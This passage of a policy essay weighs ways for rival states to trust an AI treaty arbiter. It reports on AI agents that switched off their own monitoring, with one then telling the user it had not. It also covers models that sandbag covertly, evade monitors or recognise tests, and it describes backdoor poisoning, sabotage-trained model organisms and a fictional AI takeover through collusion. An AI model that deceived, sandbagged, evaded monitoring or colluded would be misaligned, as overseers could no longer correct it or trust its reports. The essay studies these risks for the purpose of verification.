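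Auditors of an arbiter would already suspect that it favoured one of two countries. That should help, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a suspicion is much easier than coming up with the right one. In one case, an auditing agent's tools showed it features about the format of programming contests, which pointed towards a model that cheats on programming tests. The agent asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Starting with the right suspicion should therefore raise the success rate, but auditors would still have to find the circumstances in which the arbiter favours one side.

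An audit's success also depends on the kind of bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on medical models with planted biases, and the agent found racial bias most often, gender bias less often and age bias least. It did better with models that mentioned the bias in their reasoning. A loyalty that a model never mentions would presumably be among the hardest to find.

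Treutlein and colleagues tested the kind of audit Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to read the agent's reports and any conversations he chose. He classified all five versions correctly and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur.

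The agent's own reports and scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had noted the incriminating conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of results. The harmless versions also misbehaved, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. One of these harmless versions gave a false report when assigned to monitor another system.

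Catching all three is encouraging, but an audit that caught only half of all saboteurs would still catch three in a row one time in eight. Treutlein and colleagues also kept the test easy on purpose, to check whether the audit worked in basic cases. They had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. An intelligence service would take more care to prevent such disclosures.

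### Reading a model's internals

The ideal audit would find a loyalty in the model's weights before the model acted on it. Tools for reading a model's internals have so far fallen short of this. In the AuditBench experiment, they raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by about four points on the models that best resisted questioning. One tool, which pushed a model's internals towards honesty, made models report faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 22%.

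The tools sometimes help the agent find what it misses through conversation. One group of models had a hidden bias against laws regulating AI, which the agent found in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI policy, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that relied only on clever prompting.

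Even if auditors could label every feature in a model correctly, the labels would not show whether it was loyal to one state. Any model that can read a treaty between the United States and China will have features that respond to each country. The auditors would have to trace how those features affect a ruling, then decide whether the effect is a legitimate use of the facts or a preference for one side. A loyalty might also be spread over thousands of features whose labels all look harmless.

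Researchers are also trying to get models to help explain their own behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it picked up in earlier training. The add-on works on models trained in very different ways. An auditor could use such a report as a lead and check it by other means.

### Models that recognise tests

A behavioural test is weak evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it could have learned to behave well only in tests. Developers now discuss this problem in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to say that it was being tested. The company's card for Mythos 5, from the same month, reports that the model's awareness of being tested was significant and not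 always put into words. An auditor who searches the model's reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore undercount how often it recognises one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a model that behaves better than its predecessor but is harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it had more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to do badly on tests without being noticed, and it could sometimes get past the company's monitors when told to commit sabotage. OpenAI stresses that it saw such evasion mostly when it told the model to evade monitoring, and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading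 a model's reasoning.

Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes a franker line from the same card: if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." An OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring said publicly that he was very worried the model was already doing this on safety work it disliked.

Outside critics also dispute the favourable results. In one of OpenAI's main tests, models had to solve hard hacking problems, and the testers left a second answer in the testing system around the problem. Astra never tried to take it, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the set-up was easy to recognise as a test and that, in at least half of its attempts, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI has since added to the card that seeing no failures does not establish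 that the model is reliable in other settings.

An arbiter might be easier to test realistically than a coding agent. It would receive only documents in an agreed format, so the two governments could write mock cases that look just like real ones, or resubmit an old dispute with the names and dates changed. They could also mix mock cases with real ones after the arbiter had started work. A crisis would be the most important case to test and the hardest to imitate, because both governments' records would be full of events that nobody could convincingly invent.

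### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in which its AI agents interfered with the systems that monitor them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). On 3 October an agent repairing some software switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's chat system, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other incident, which came to light on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitor to make it match an existing example, then told the user it had not done so.

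Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that routine instructions allowed weakening them. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), which adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, and said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

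Neither incident points to a secret loyalty, and OpenAI noticed and published both. But two weeks later the company still could not explain why the agents had acted as they did, even though it had built the models and had their weights, their training data and a record of the agents' actions. If an arbiter cleared a state that had cheated, the arbiter's builder might be just as unable to tell whether it had misread the evidence or was pursuing a hidden goal. The other government would then have to decide whether to believe that the builder did not know.

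By September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### When the auditor is a rival

Nearly all of these audits took place inside the company that made the model or with its help. Scher and Thiergart observe that outside evaluations rely almost entirely on trusting developers not to work against them. They identify three requirements for the United States and China to evaluate each other's models. The auditor must know that it has the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the tests must measure what they are supposed to measure.

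Attestation can largely meet the requirement that the arbiter run the right model, if the hardware is secure. The builder also has to be disciplined about changes, because AI companies often keep changing a model after outside testers have seen it. If a government audits a model in March and the arbiter starts work in June with slightly different weights, the government hasn't audited the version in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure log of every change, which could show that the June version differs only a little from the March one. That would help, but even a small change might alter the arbiter's loyalty.

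Access is a harder problem because the auditor needs to see what the builder wants to keep secret. The 2025 experiment suggests that a rival should see the weights and the training data, and Scher and Thiergart agree that effective evaluations may require examining a model's internals or retraining it. But this access would expose much of what the builder's companies know about making powerful AI. The builder could confine the rival's auditors to a guarded room, let them run only experiments that both sides had approved, and search them on the way out, but they would still remember what they had learned.

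The auditor also has secrets to protect, because its tests would reveal what it is worried about and perhaps what its spies have found out. If Chinese auditors tried one odd phrase in hundreds of cases, American officials might guess that an informant had told Beijing about a hidden trigger. The auditors would also want to keep their methods private, because a builder that knew exactly how they searched could prepare for it.

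Like Shumailov and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart suggest leaving the examination to an AI system that both sides trust, which they call an "evaluations bot". But the two states would first need to agree on a bot that neither suspects of disloyalty, which is the same problem they have with the arbiter. The bot could at least be a smaller and simpler model than the arbiter. Even so, a bot that works well in one setting may not work well in another. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that what an automated auditor gets out of a model can depend on the background information the auditor is given.

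People are another source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect staff interviews and whistleblower protections to be among the most useful ways to check many kinds of promise, and neither needs new technology. Inspectors could ask the engineers who trained the arbiter, one at a time and in a neutral country, whether anyone had told them to leave something out of the records. This would work badly if only two or three people knew, or if AI systems had done the work.

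Even with perfect security and full access, the tests might not be good enough. Scher and Thiergart see security as a set of narrow technical problems, but effective evaluation as a long scientific effort. In 2024 they advised against relying on existing tests to tell whether a rival's model would follow agreed rules of behaviour, partly because the developers might have corrupted the results.

Rivals could try to improve the tests together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers the dangers, which include leaking secrets, making a rival's AI more capable and giving the rival a chance to plant backdoors in anything the two sides build together. It finds that verification research is one of the safer areas for cooperation. As a precedent, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the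 basic designs of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Methods for finding accidental goals seem suitable for the two countries to share, since neither wants AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Sharing methods for finding planted loyalties is more awkward, because each government would show the other how it plans to detect them.

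### How much a passed audit should reassure

Suppose an audit catches 80% of disloyal systems and wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones, and a government thinks a system has a 10% chance of being disloyal. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be disloyal and 900 loyal. The audit would pass 20 of the disloyal systems and 855 of the loyal ones, so a system that passed would have a 20 in 875 chance of being disloyal, or about 2.3%.

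A more suspicious rival government might start at 50%. Of 1,000 systems, it would expect 500 to be disloyal and 100 of those to pass the audit, along with 475 of the loyal ones. After a pass, it would still see a 100 in 575 chance, or about 17%, that the system is disloyal, while the builder's government may think the same result settles the matter.

The table repeats the calculation with two success rates from AuditBench. These rates are only a rough guide, because the agent in that experiment had to identify what was wrong with a model, not just detect that something was wrong. The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption throughout.

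| Disloyal systems the audit catches | Suspicion after a pass, starting from 10% | Suspicion after a pass, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (assumed) | 2.3% | 17% |
| 58% (best tool in AuditBench) | 5% | 31% |
| 22% (average on the hardest models) | 8% | 45% |

An audit will probably catch fewer planted loyalties than accidental ones, since the builder would be working against the audit. The suspicious government should therefore expect to be nearer the bottom of the table than the top. A second clean audit would reduce its suspicion from 17% to about 4% if the two audits erred independently. But auditors who use similar tools are likely to miss the same things, so the reduction would be smaller.

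If the system failed an audit, the two governments could disagree even more about its loyalty. A builder's government that had put the chance of a planted loyalty at 1% before the audit would put it at 14% afterward, and conclude that the result was probably a false alarm. Its rival, starting from 50%, would be 94% sure that the system had a planted loyalty.

Supporters of AI arbiters can reply that states have never had certainty and need only enough assurance to make an agreement worthwhile. Scher and Thiergart define verification as a way to give one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules. In the 1980s the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze set a similar standard for nuclear treaties. He argued that inspections had to catch any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond, but did not have to catch every violation.

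How much assurance a state needs depends on what it stands to lose. If it sees a 17% chance that the arbiter is disloyal, accepting is worth the risk as long as it would lose less than about five times as much from a disloyal arbiter as it would gain from an honest one. At 2.3%, it could tolerate a loss about 43 times as large as the gain. The loss from a disloyal fact-finder might well stay below that higher threshold, because a state that has its own satellites and can leave the agreement limits the damage from false reports. But a state could lose its independence to an arbiter with the power to disable its AI chips or command weapons, so even a 2.3% chance of disloyalty might be too high.

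## Ways to produce an arbiter both sides could accept

Even a good audit of a finished system would leave a suspicious government with serious doubts. Two states could instead produce the arbiter in a way that relies less on an audit. They could each train a model and compare the answers, build one model together, or bind their own AI systems to the treaty. They could also settle for an older model that both know well, or have AI write monitoring software and check it by machine.

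### Two models that have to agree

Scientists of all religions give the same account of when the dinosaurs lived, even though creation stories differ from one religion to another. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, made this comparison in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. An outsider who cannot judge the fossils can still see that people with opposed beliefs keep reaching the same conclusion.

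Shulman expects AI to extend this to politics and foreign affairs. If groups that distrust each other train models to predict events accurately, and then use interpretability tools to extract what each model represents as true, the models should give the same answers. Those answers would be a Schelling point, an option that stands out to everyone, so the groups could settle on them without trusting each other.

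Two states could turn this into a procedure for checking a limit on AI training:

1. The governments agree on a way of training models for accuracy and on some rules of good reasoning. One of Shulman's suggestions is to ask what the model would conclude if the parties swapped places. He wants the rules to be few and simple, so that nobody can write the answers they want into them.
2. Each government trains its own model and keeps the weights secret.
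3. They try both models on questions whose answers they already know, such as what happened in the year after the training data ends.
4. Both models read the same records inside a sealed machine, which releases a ruling only if they agree.

Neither side reveals its weights, and each has to trust only its own model. A hidden loyalty in the American model could not by itself produce a false ruling against China, because the Chinese model would have to reach the same finding.

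However, this gives each state a veto. A state that prepares its own records can put a harmless-looking phrase in them and train its model to report no violation whenever that phrase appears. The models would then disagree about a real violation, and the rival could not tell whether the disagreement was honest. The states could let any disagreement trigger a human inspection, but then either could rig its model to make accusations and inspect whatever it liked. A quota on inspections would limit this abuse. The New START nuclear treaty, for example, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

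Leaders have much less reason to rig a model that advises only them than one that arbitrates between them and a rival, and Shulman's argument is stronger for such private advisers. Separate advisers could bring two governments' estimates of who would win a war closer together without any arbiter, at least when both governments have the same evidence.

Agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence that a ruling is correct if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each gives the wrong yes-or-no answer in 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1% of cases and both are right in 81%, so a ruling they agree on is wrong about 1.2% of the time. If half of each model's errors coincide with the other's, both are wrong in 5% of cases and right in 85%, so a ruling they agree on is wrong about 5.6% of the time.

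Real models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas two models guessing among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Common training data may also explain why American and Chinese models were both lenient towards China and Russia in the CSIS test.

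The governments could insist on separate training data, but the systems might still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Some inputs caused as many as eight versions to fail, apparently because people make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

Comparing models should therefore protect the states better against planted loyalties than against errors. A loyalty that one government planted in its model would be missing from the other side's model, unless the other side had trained its model on the first model's answers.

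Shulman thinks the problem would be fairly easy in a technologically mature world, where any country could train such a model from textbook knowledge. It is harder early on, when one state has a large lead and will not hand over its model weights because they give it most of its bargaining power. With the present gap of less than a year, both countries could probably train adequate models for some kinds of dispute. But Shulman expects progress to become much faster once AI automates AI research, and a lead of a few months would then matter far more.

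### Building one model together

A state that cannot match its rival's model might prefer to help build a shared one. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into the new laboratory so that it could hire the best researchers and buy the most computing power in the world.

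The laboratory would train one base model and tune it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The countries would also take roughly equal shares of the computing power for running the models. Goldstein and Salib point out that otherwise one country might run 10,000 times as many copies as the other.

The joint laboratory is meant to end the AI race, but it could also tune another version of its base model to settle disputes. Engineers from both countries would have watched every stage of the training, so each side would have much more reason to trust the model than one its rival had built alone. Britain and Norway came to trust their radiation detector in the same way, by designing it together.

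Goldstein and Salib rejected a simpler arrangement, in which each country promises to share its best model, because a state could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. A joint laboratory avoids this problem only if its models remain the best in the world. That may be difficult, because engineers who go home will take all of the laboratory's knowledge with them. A secret national project could start from that knowledge and would need only a small improvement to be ahead.

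It would also be hard to stop either party from sabotaging the shared model. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents were enough to give both small and fairly large models a simple backdoor. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model tested. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. A loyalty to one country would be harder to plant, but a single engineer with access to the data could try.

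Having people from both sides present does not guarantee that anyone will notice tampering. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, after investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. The code had been public the whole time, and the contributor who planted the backdoor had spent more than two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer.

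The laboratory could require one engineer from each country to approve every change, and both governments could keep a full record of the training and rerun parts of it. Shulman doubts that even a complete history of a project, including every team meeting, would rule out sabotage, but he thinks a fuller history gives a saboteur more chances to slip up. The laboratory would also need AI to write much of its code, so it would have to choose whose AI to use at the start.

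This approach exposes more secrets than any other, which Goldstein and Salib consider an advantage. They argue that although leaks cost competing companies money, they make a race less likely between rivals who both need to keep up. The US government would disagree while the United States is ahead. Splitting computing power equally would also give China capacity that US chip export controls are meant to deny it.

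The leaders of the US and China agreed only in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on the subject with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts that the official dialogue will take at least one to two years and will not end in a single arms-control treaty. In both countries several agencies compete for the job of assessing the most advanced AI, so neither government has an obvious body to represent it in a joint project.

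A much smaller laboratory would be easier to agree on. It could start from a model whose weights are already public and only adapt it for arbitration. Neither side would have to reveal its best methods, but the arbiter would be less capable than either side's own AI.

### Binding each side's own AI to the treaty

Each state could also use its own AI agents instead of sharing a system. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments design their agents to follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. It extends a proposal by O'Keefe and others for AI agents that obey domestic law. A treaty-following agent would refuse an official's instruction to start a training run larger than the treaty allows.

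The governments would negotiate the treaty, and then each would build the constraint into its own agents. Each would have to show the other, perhaps by attestation, that it uses only the constrained agents. Neither would have to reveal what its agents were working on, so inspections could be less intrusive.

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that states will need AI agents that follow treaties because ordinary agents will make treaties harder to keep. It calls agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to the law "henchmen". Human officials sometimes refuse an illegal order, leak it to a newspaper or worry about prosecution, and henchmen would be much less likely to. Henchmen might also break a treaty without being ordered to, if they judged that this would help their government. The rival state would probably assume that somebody had given the order.

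The paper cites experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they could delegate a task to AI. Machines also complied with requests to cheat much more often than human helpers did. The paper proposes making a state legally responsible for what its agents do, to stop the government from disowning them.

Each side's AI could also negotiate the treaty, as the delegates in Forethought's design would. A government would need to trust only its own delegate, and its officials could read the text before signing.

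The two sides' agents would still have to interpret that text, and they could disagree in good faith. If the treaty limits "a training run" and one state improves a finished model with months of further training, its own agent might conclude that this is a new run while the rival's agent concludes that it is a continuation of the original one.

*Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to handle such differences. First, the agents could apply the standard rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and may also consult the negotiating record. But two agents can still disagree after applying them, and the question would then go back to the diplomats. Second, the treaty could contain its own rules of interpretation and set up a court or arbitral panel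 whose rulings the agents would follow.

Both states would still have to accept the panel, but this problem is milder than finding an arbiter for every question. The panel would hear only the questions on which the agents disagreed, and these might be few enough for human arbitrators to decide. An agent could also ask the panel before acting and wait for its answer. That would be safe but slow, and a government in a crisis might not wait months for permission.

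The constraint also binds only the agents that have it. A government could give the forbidden task to an unconstrained agent or to people, so the paper raises the question of whether a treaty should cover every agent a state deploys. It leaves agents deployed by private companies for later work. This is a large gap for a treaty on AI training, since private companies do most of the training in both countries.

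Checking that the constraint works is no easier than auditing an arbiter. Each government would build its own agents and might prefer a constraint that failed when it mattered. The rival could limit its losses by keeping its own agents free to respond if the treaty broke down.

### If the builders collude

A joint laboratory and a pair of AI negotiators both rely on rivalry for safety, because each side has reason to catch the other cheating. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario written by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors to make an argument, includes a story in which this safeguard fails. In an introduction included in Manuel's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo says the team is "highly uncertain" and hopes the story will help people prepare.

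In the darker of the scenario's two endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems have both won their governments' trust while pursuing goals of their own. The two countries build up their armies until war looks likely, and then the AIs negotiate a peace treaty. The treaty centres on a successor called Consensus-1, which the two AIs design together to uphold it. Both countries replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that can run only Consensus-1, and the old systems shut themselves down.

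People celebrate, but Consensus-1 keeps the bargain the two AIs made with each other. It pursues a compromise between their goals that leaves humans out, and eventually kills everyone.

The story isn't evidence that AI systems would behave this way, but it exposes an assumption in much of the work on neutral arbiters. American and Chinese auditors would each test Consensus-1 for a bias towards the other country, and it could pass both tests because it favours neither. Rivals who check each other's work will tend to miss a fault that harms both equally.

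The story could come true only if both systems were misaligned and both governments let them design the successor without being able to check the result. The AIs would also have to solve a commitment problem, since each could gain by cheating the other. In the story they solve it by building their agreement into Consensus-1. Less capable systems might not be able to do this. Governments could also make collusion harder by using models from several developers, letting them communicate only in text that people read, and rewarding any model that reported a plot.

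Human builders could collude as well. If a treaty limited the size of AI models, American and Chinese AI companies would both profit from an arbiter that was slow to notice violations. Their engineers could produce one without discussing it, just by being less careful about slow detection than about bias towards one country.

### An older model that both have studied

The two governments could pick an older model whose weights are already public, repair any faults they find and put it in a sealed machine. Both could have studied such a model for years, and it would be less capable of a plot like the one in *AI 2027*. Apart from the records in each case, neither government would have to reveal anything it had not already published.

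Choosing an older model gives some protection against planted loyalties. To plant one for use in arbitration, a company that released a model in 2025 would have had to guess that two governments might one day choose it as an arbiter, and nobody can alter the copies that people downloaded then. The company might still have planted a general preference for its own country, but both governments would have had plenty of time to look for one.

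The obvious drawback is that the arbiter would be less capable than the best models. Open-weight models already trail the best closed ones, and a model that both sides had studied for two years would be further behind. It might be good enough to compare data-centre logs with electricity bills but easy to fool with a clever forgery.

Each government would also have a reason to withhold some of its findings. If Chinese researchers discovered that a certain layout of records confused the model, Beijing could report the fault and have it repaired, or keep it secret and exploit it when China needed a favourable ruling. The two states could make withholding less useful by replacing the model every year or so, although each new model would have been studied less.

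Shulman suggests a way for a weaker, trusted model to make use of a strong AI that nobody trusts. The strong AI presents its evidence and reasoning, and the weaker model cross-examines it. This relies on arguments often being easier to check than to find. Ideally, the strong AI could pass only by being truthful, so it would have to follow rules that make deception difficult, such as stating in advance what it expects to find and answering follow-up questions consistently.

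Shulman points to an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors, and looked for ways to use its code without letting the backdoors through. They used the weaker GPT-3.5 as a trusted monitor. Their methods helped but were not perfect.

Later results suggest that the gap between the models can't be too large. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often a model would succeed in overseeing one rated 400 points higher on a scale like the one used for chess players. The weaker model would succeed about 52% of the time when judging a debate, but only 10% when looking for backdoors in code. An arbiter two years out of date might do worse.

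The states would also need proof that the answers came from the model they had studied. Attestation provides this, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, which will usually be American. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes an alternative that relies on mathematics. A provider commits to a particular model, then attaches a short cryptographic proof to each answer showing that this model produced it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements to slow AI development.

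A proof like this would stop a host from quietly substituting another model, even on a machine that neither state fully trusted. It would not keep the records secret from the machine's owner or show that the model's answer was right. Larger computations take more computing power to prove, which is another reason to prefer a small model.

### Software that comes with a proof

For some jobs the states do not need to trust a model at all, because they can use AI to write an ordinary program and then check the program. Programmers usually do this by testing, which covers only the inputs they try. Formal verification instead produces a mathematical proof that the program does what a written specification requires for every input in some range. The procedure could work like this:

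1. Engineers and lawyers from both countries write the specification together. It might tell the program to add up the computing hours recorded for each training run, report whether any total exceeds the limit, and output nothing else.
2. An AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Either country's AI will do.
3. Each government runs the proof through a checking program on its own computers.
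4. They install the program in a sealed machine and confirm by its hash that it is the version they checked.

Even a disloyal AI could not write a faulty program that passed the check. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI is well suited to writing proofs because nonsense does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the AI tries again. The checker is small enough for people to examine thoroughly.

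Until recently, formal verification took too much expert labour to be practical for most software. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

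Claude started from existing tests that feed random data into a library through 239 entry points. It generalized each test into a claim that the program will finish without crashing or misusing memory on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, then proved the claim. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site. Nobody will read them all, but a program called Rocq can check them. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed.

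Most of these proofs show only that a program will not crash, but a treaty monitor would also have to get the right answer. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved correctness of this kind, showing that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard. A program that adds up computing hours and compares the total with a limit should be no harder to specify.

The proofs assume fault-free hardware and cover only programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, a type that is rare in data centres. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for one complete program on x86 processors, which are much more common but harder to model. Both projects verified the finished machine code, so neither proof depends on the compiler that produced it. A government worried about the remaining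 gaps could keep its monitor simple enough to fit the proofs' assumptions.

The checker could also contain a mistake. Developers of Rocq, then called Coq, estimated a few years ago that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. Such bugs matter little when honest programmers use Rocq, but a disloyal AI could search for one and use it to get a false proof accepted. Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker that has itself been verified. The two states could also each write their own checker and accept only proofs that pass both.

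The specification is a more serious weakness. If it identifies a training run by its job number, a state could train a model for a month, stop, and continue under a new number. The program would count two small runs and report that the state had complied, and the proof would still be correct. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the main difficulty.

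A program can be proved to match a formal description and still differ from the real system being described. Claude wrote a Python interpreter and proved that it follows a formal description of part of the Python language. OpenNET reports that the interpreter gave the same result as standard Python on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, which leaves roughly 850 differences. These were all known edge cases, but a state looking for a loophole would look at such cases.

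People have to compare the specification with the treaty by hand. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into getting the statements and definitions right, over dozens of rounds of review. A full cryptographic protocol could require auditing a thousand lines. Two governments can audit that much, since treaties often have much longer technical annexes, but they could not audit the billions of weights in an AI model this way.

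Many of the questions an arbiter faces will not fit this form:

- A program can prove things about the records it receives but not whether they are true or whether a state has a data centre that appears in none of them.
- It cannot decide which of two contradictory witnesses to believe.
- It cannot say whether a state broke the agreement deliberately, or whether a violation is serious enough to justify leaving.
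- It cannot propose a compromise on terms that nobody has written down.

This method also cannot yet prove that an AI arbiter is fair, because nobody knows how to express "treats both states fairly" as a formal statement about a model's weights.

States can avoid some questions of judgement by writing stricter rules. For example, the treaty could apply a single limit to all the computing used to train models descended from the same original weights. A program could then apply the limit to further training without deciding whether it was "the same run", provided the records showed which weights each run started from. However, the rule would also restrict some harmless work, such as small repairs to an old model already near the limit.

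### Combining the approaches

The two states could combine these approaches. Software proved correct could do the counting, an older model could read the documents that the software cannot interpret, and human arbitrators could take the remaining cases. This would give the states a fairly trustworthy fact-finder without either having to accept the other's best AI. Mediating a major dispute, or ruling on one that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen, would probably still require a stronger model.

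The table compares the approaches. The times are rough judgements and assume that both governments want an agreement.

| Approach | Ability | Assurance | Secrets exposed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side trains a model and they compare answers | High if both sides have strong models, but either can block a ruling | Good against a loyalty planted in one model, weaker against shared errors | Case records, inside a sealed machine; weights stay secret | Months, once both sides have capable models |
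| Joint laboratory | Potentially the highest | Both sides watch the training, but one saboteur might succeed | Most of both sides' methods, data and expertise | Several years |
| Each side's AI follows the treaty | High for routine compliance; hard questions go to a panel | Depends on proving which agents a state uses; does not cover people or other agents | Which agents are running, but not their work | Years, including negotiations |
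| Older open model | Enough for checking records; easier to fool | Long study by both sides, but no proof of loyalty | Case records, inside a sealed machine | Months to a year of joint study |
| Software with machine-checked proofs | Counting and applying fixed rules only | Very high for whatever the specification covers | Case records, inside a sealed machine; the specification is shared | Weeks to write and prove; longer to agree on the specification |

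## Verification that does not depend on trusting an AI

An AI arbiter is worth its risks only if it can do something that two states could not do without it, and they may not need it to find facts. Since 2025 several groups have designed ways to check compliance with an agreement on AI using measuring devices, sales records and human inspectors. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. These are expensive, come from a few factories and sit in large buildings that use a great deal of power, so a government can count them far more easily than it can judge an AI system's loyalty.

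### Four designs

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes difficult conditions: states could train large models across many small data centres, algorithms might improve quickly, and a treaty might have to cover secret military uses of AI. It still concludes that a few years of serious effort could make rules about data centres verifiable. The two states would install narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in their data centres and set up a separate data centre, verified by both, to run the necessary checks without exposing either side's secrets.

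The report rates what states could verify today and after five years of work. If two states pooled chips for a joint project, they could already check how the project used them. They cannot yet check compliance with rules about what each other's data centres compute, but they could after five years. Verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited", because no army wants a rival's monitoring device in its drones.

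Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the job in two. Inspectors must confirm that a state uses its declared chips as it says, and that it has no large undeclared stock. The paper describes six layers of evidence for this:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network cables between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
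- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

Each layer, once fully developed, should be able to verify compliance by itself. Even if each caught only half of all violations, six independent layers would miss fewer than 2%. But the layers would not be fully independent, because a state that kept its staff loyal and silent would weaken the last three at once. Those three are also the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the other three (the chip features, taps and sensors) until engineers make substantial progress. For example, nobody can yet use the traffic between a cluster's chips to prove that the cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

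The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each country would also do its own checking.

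*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed design. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not expect it to happen by default.

### From declaration to finding

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out how the two countries check each other in the story:

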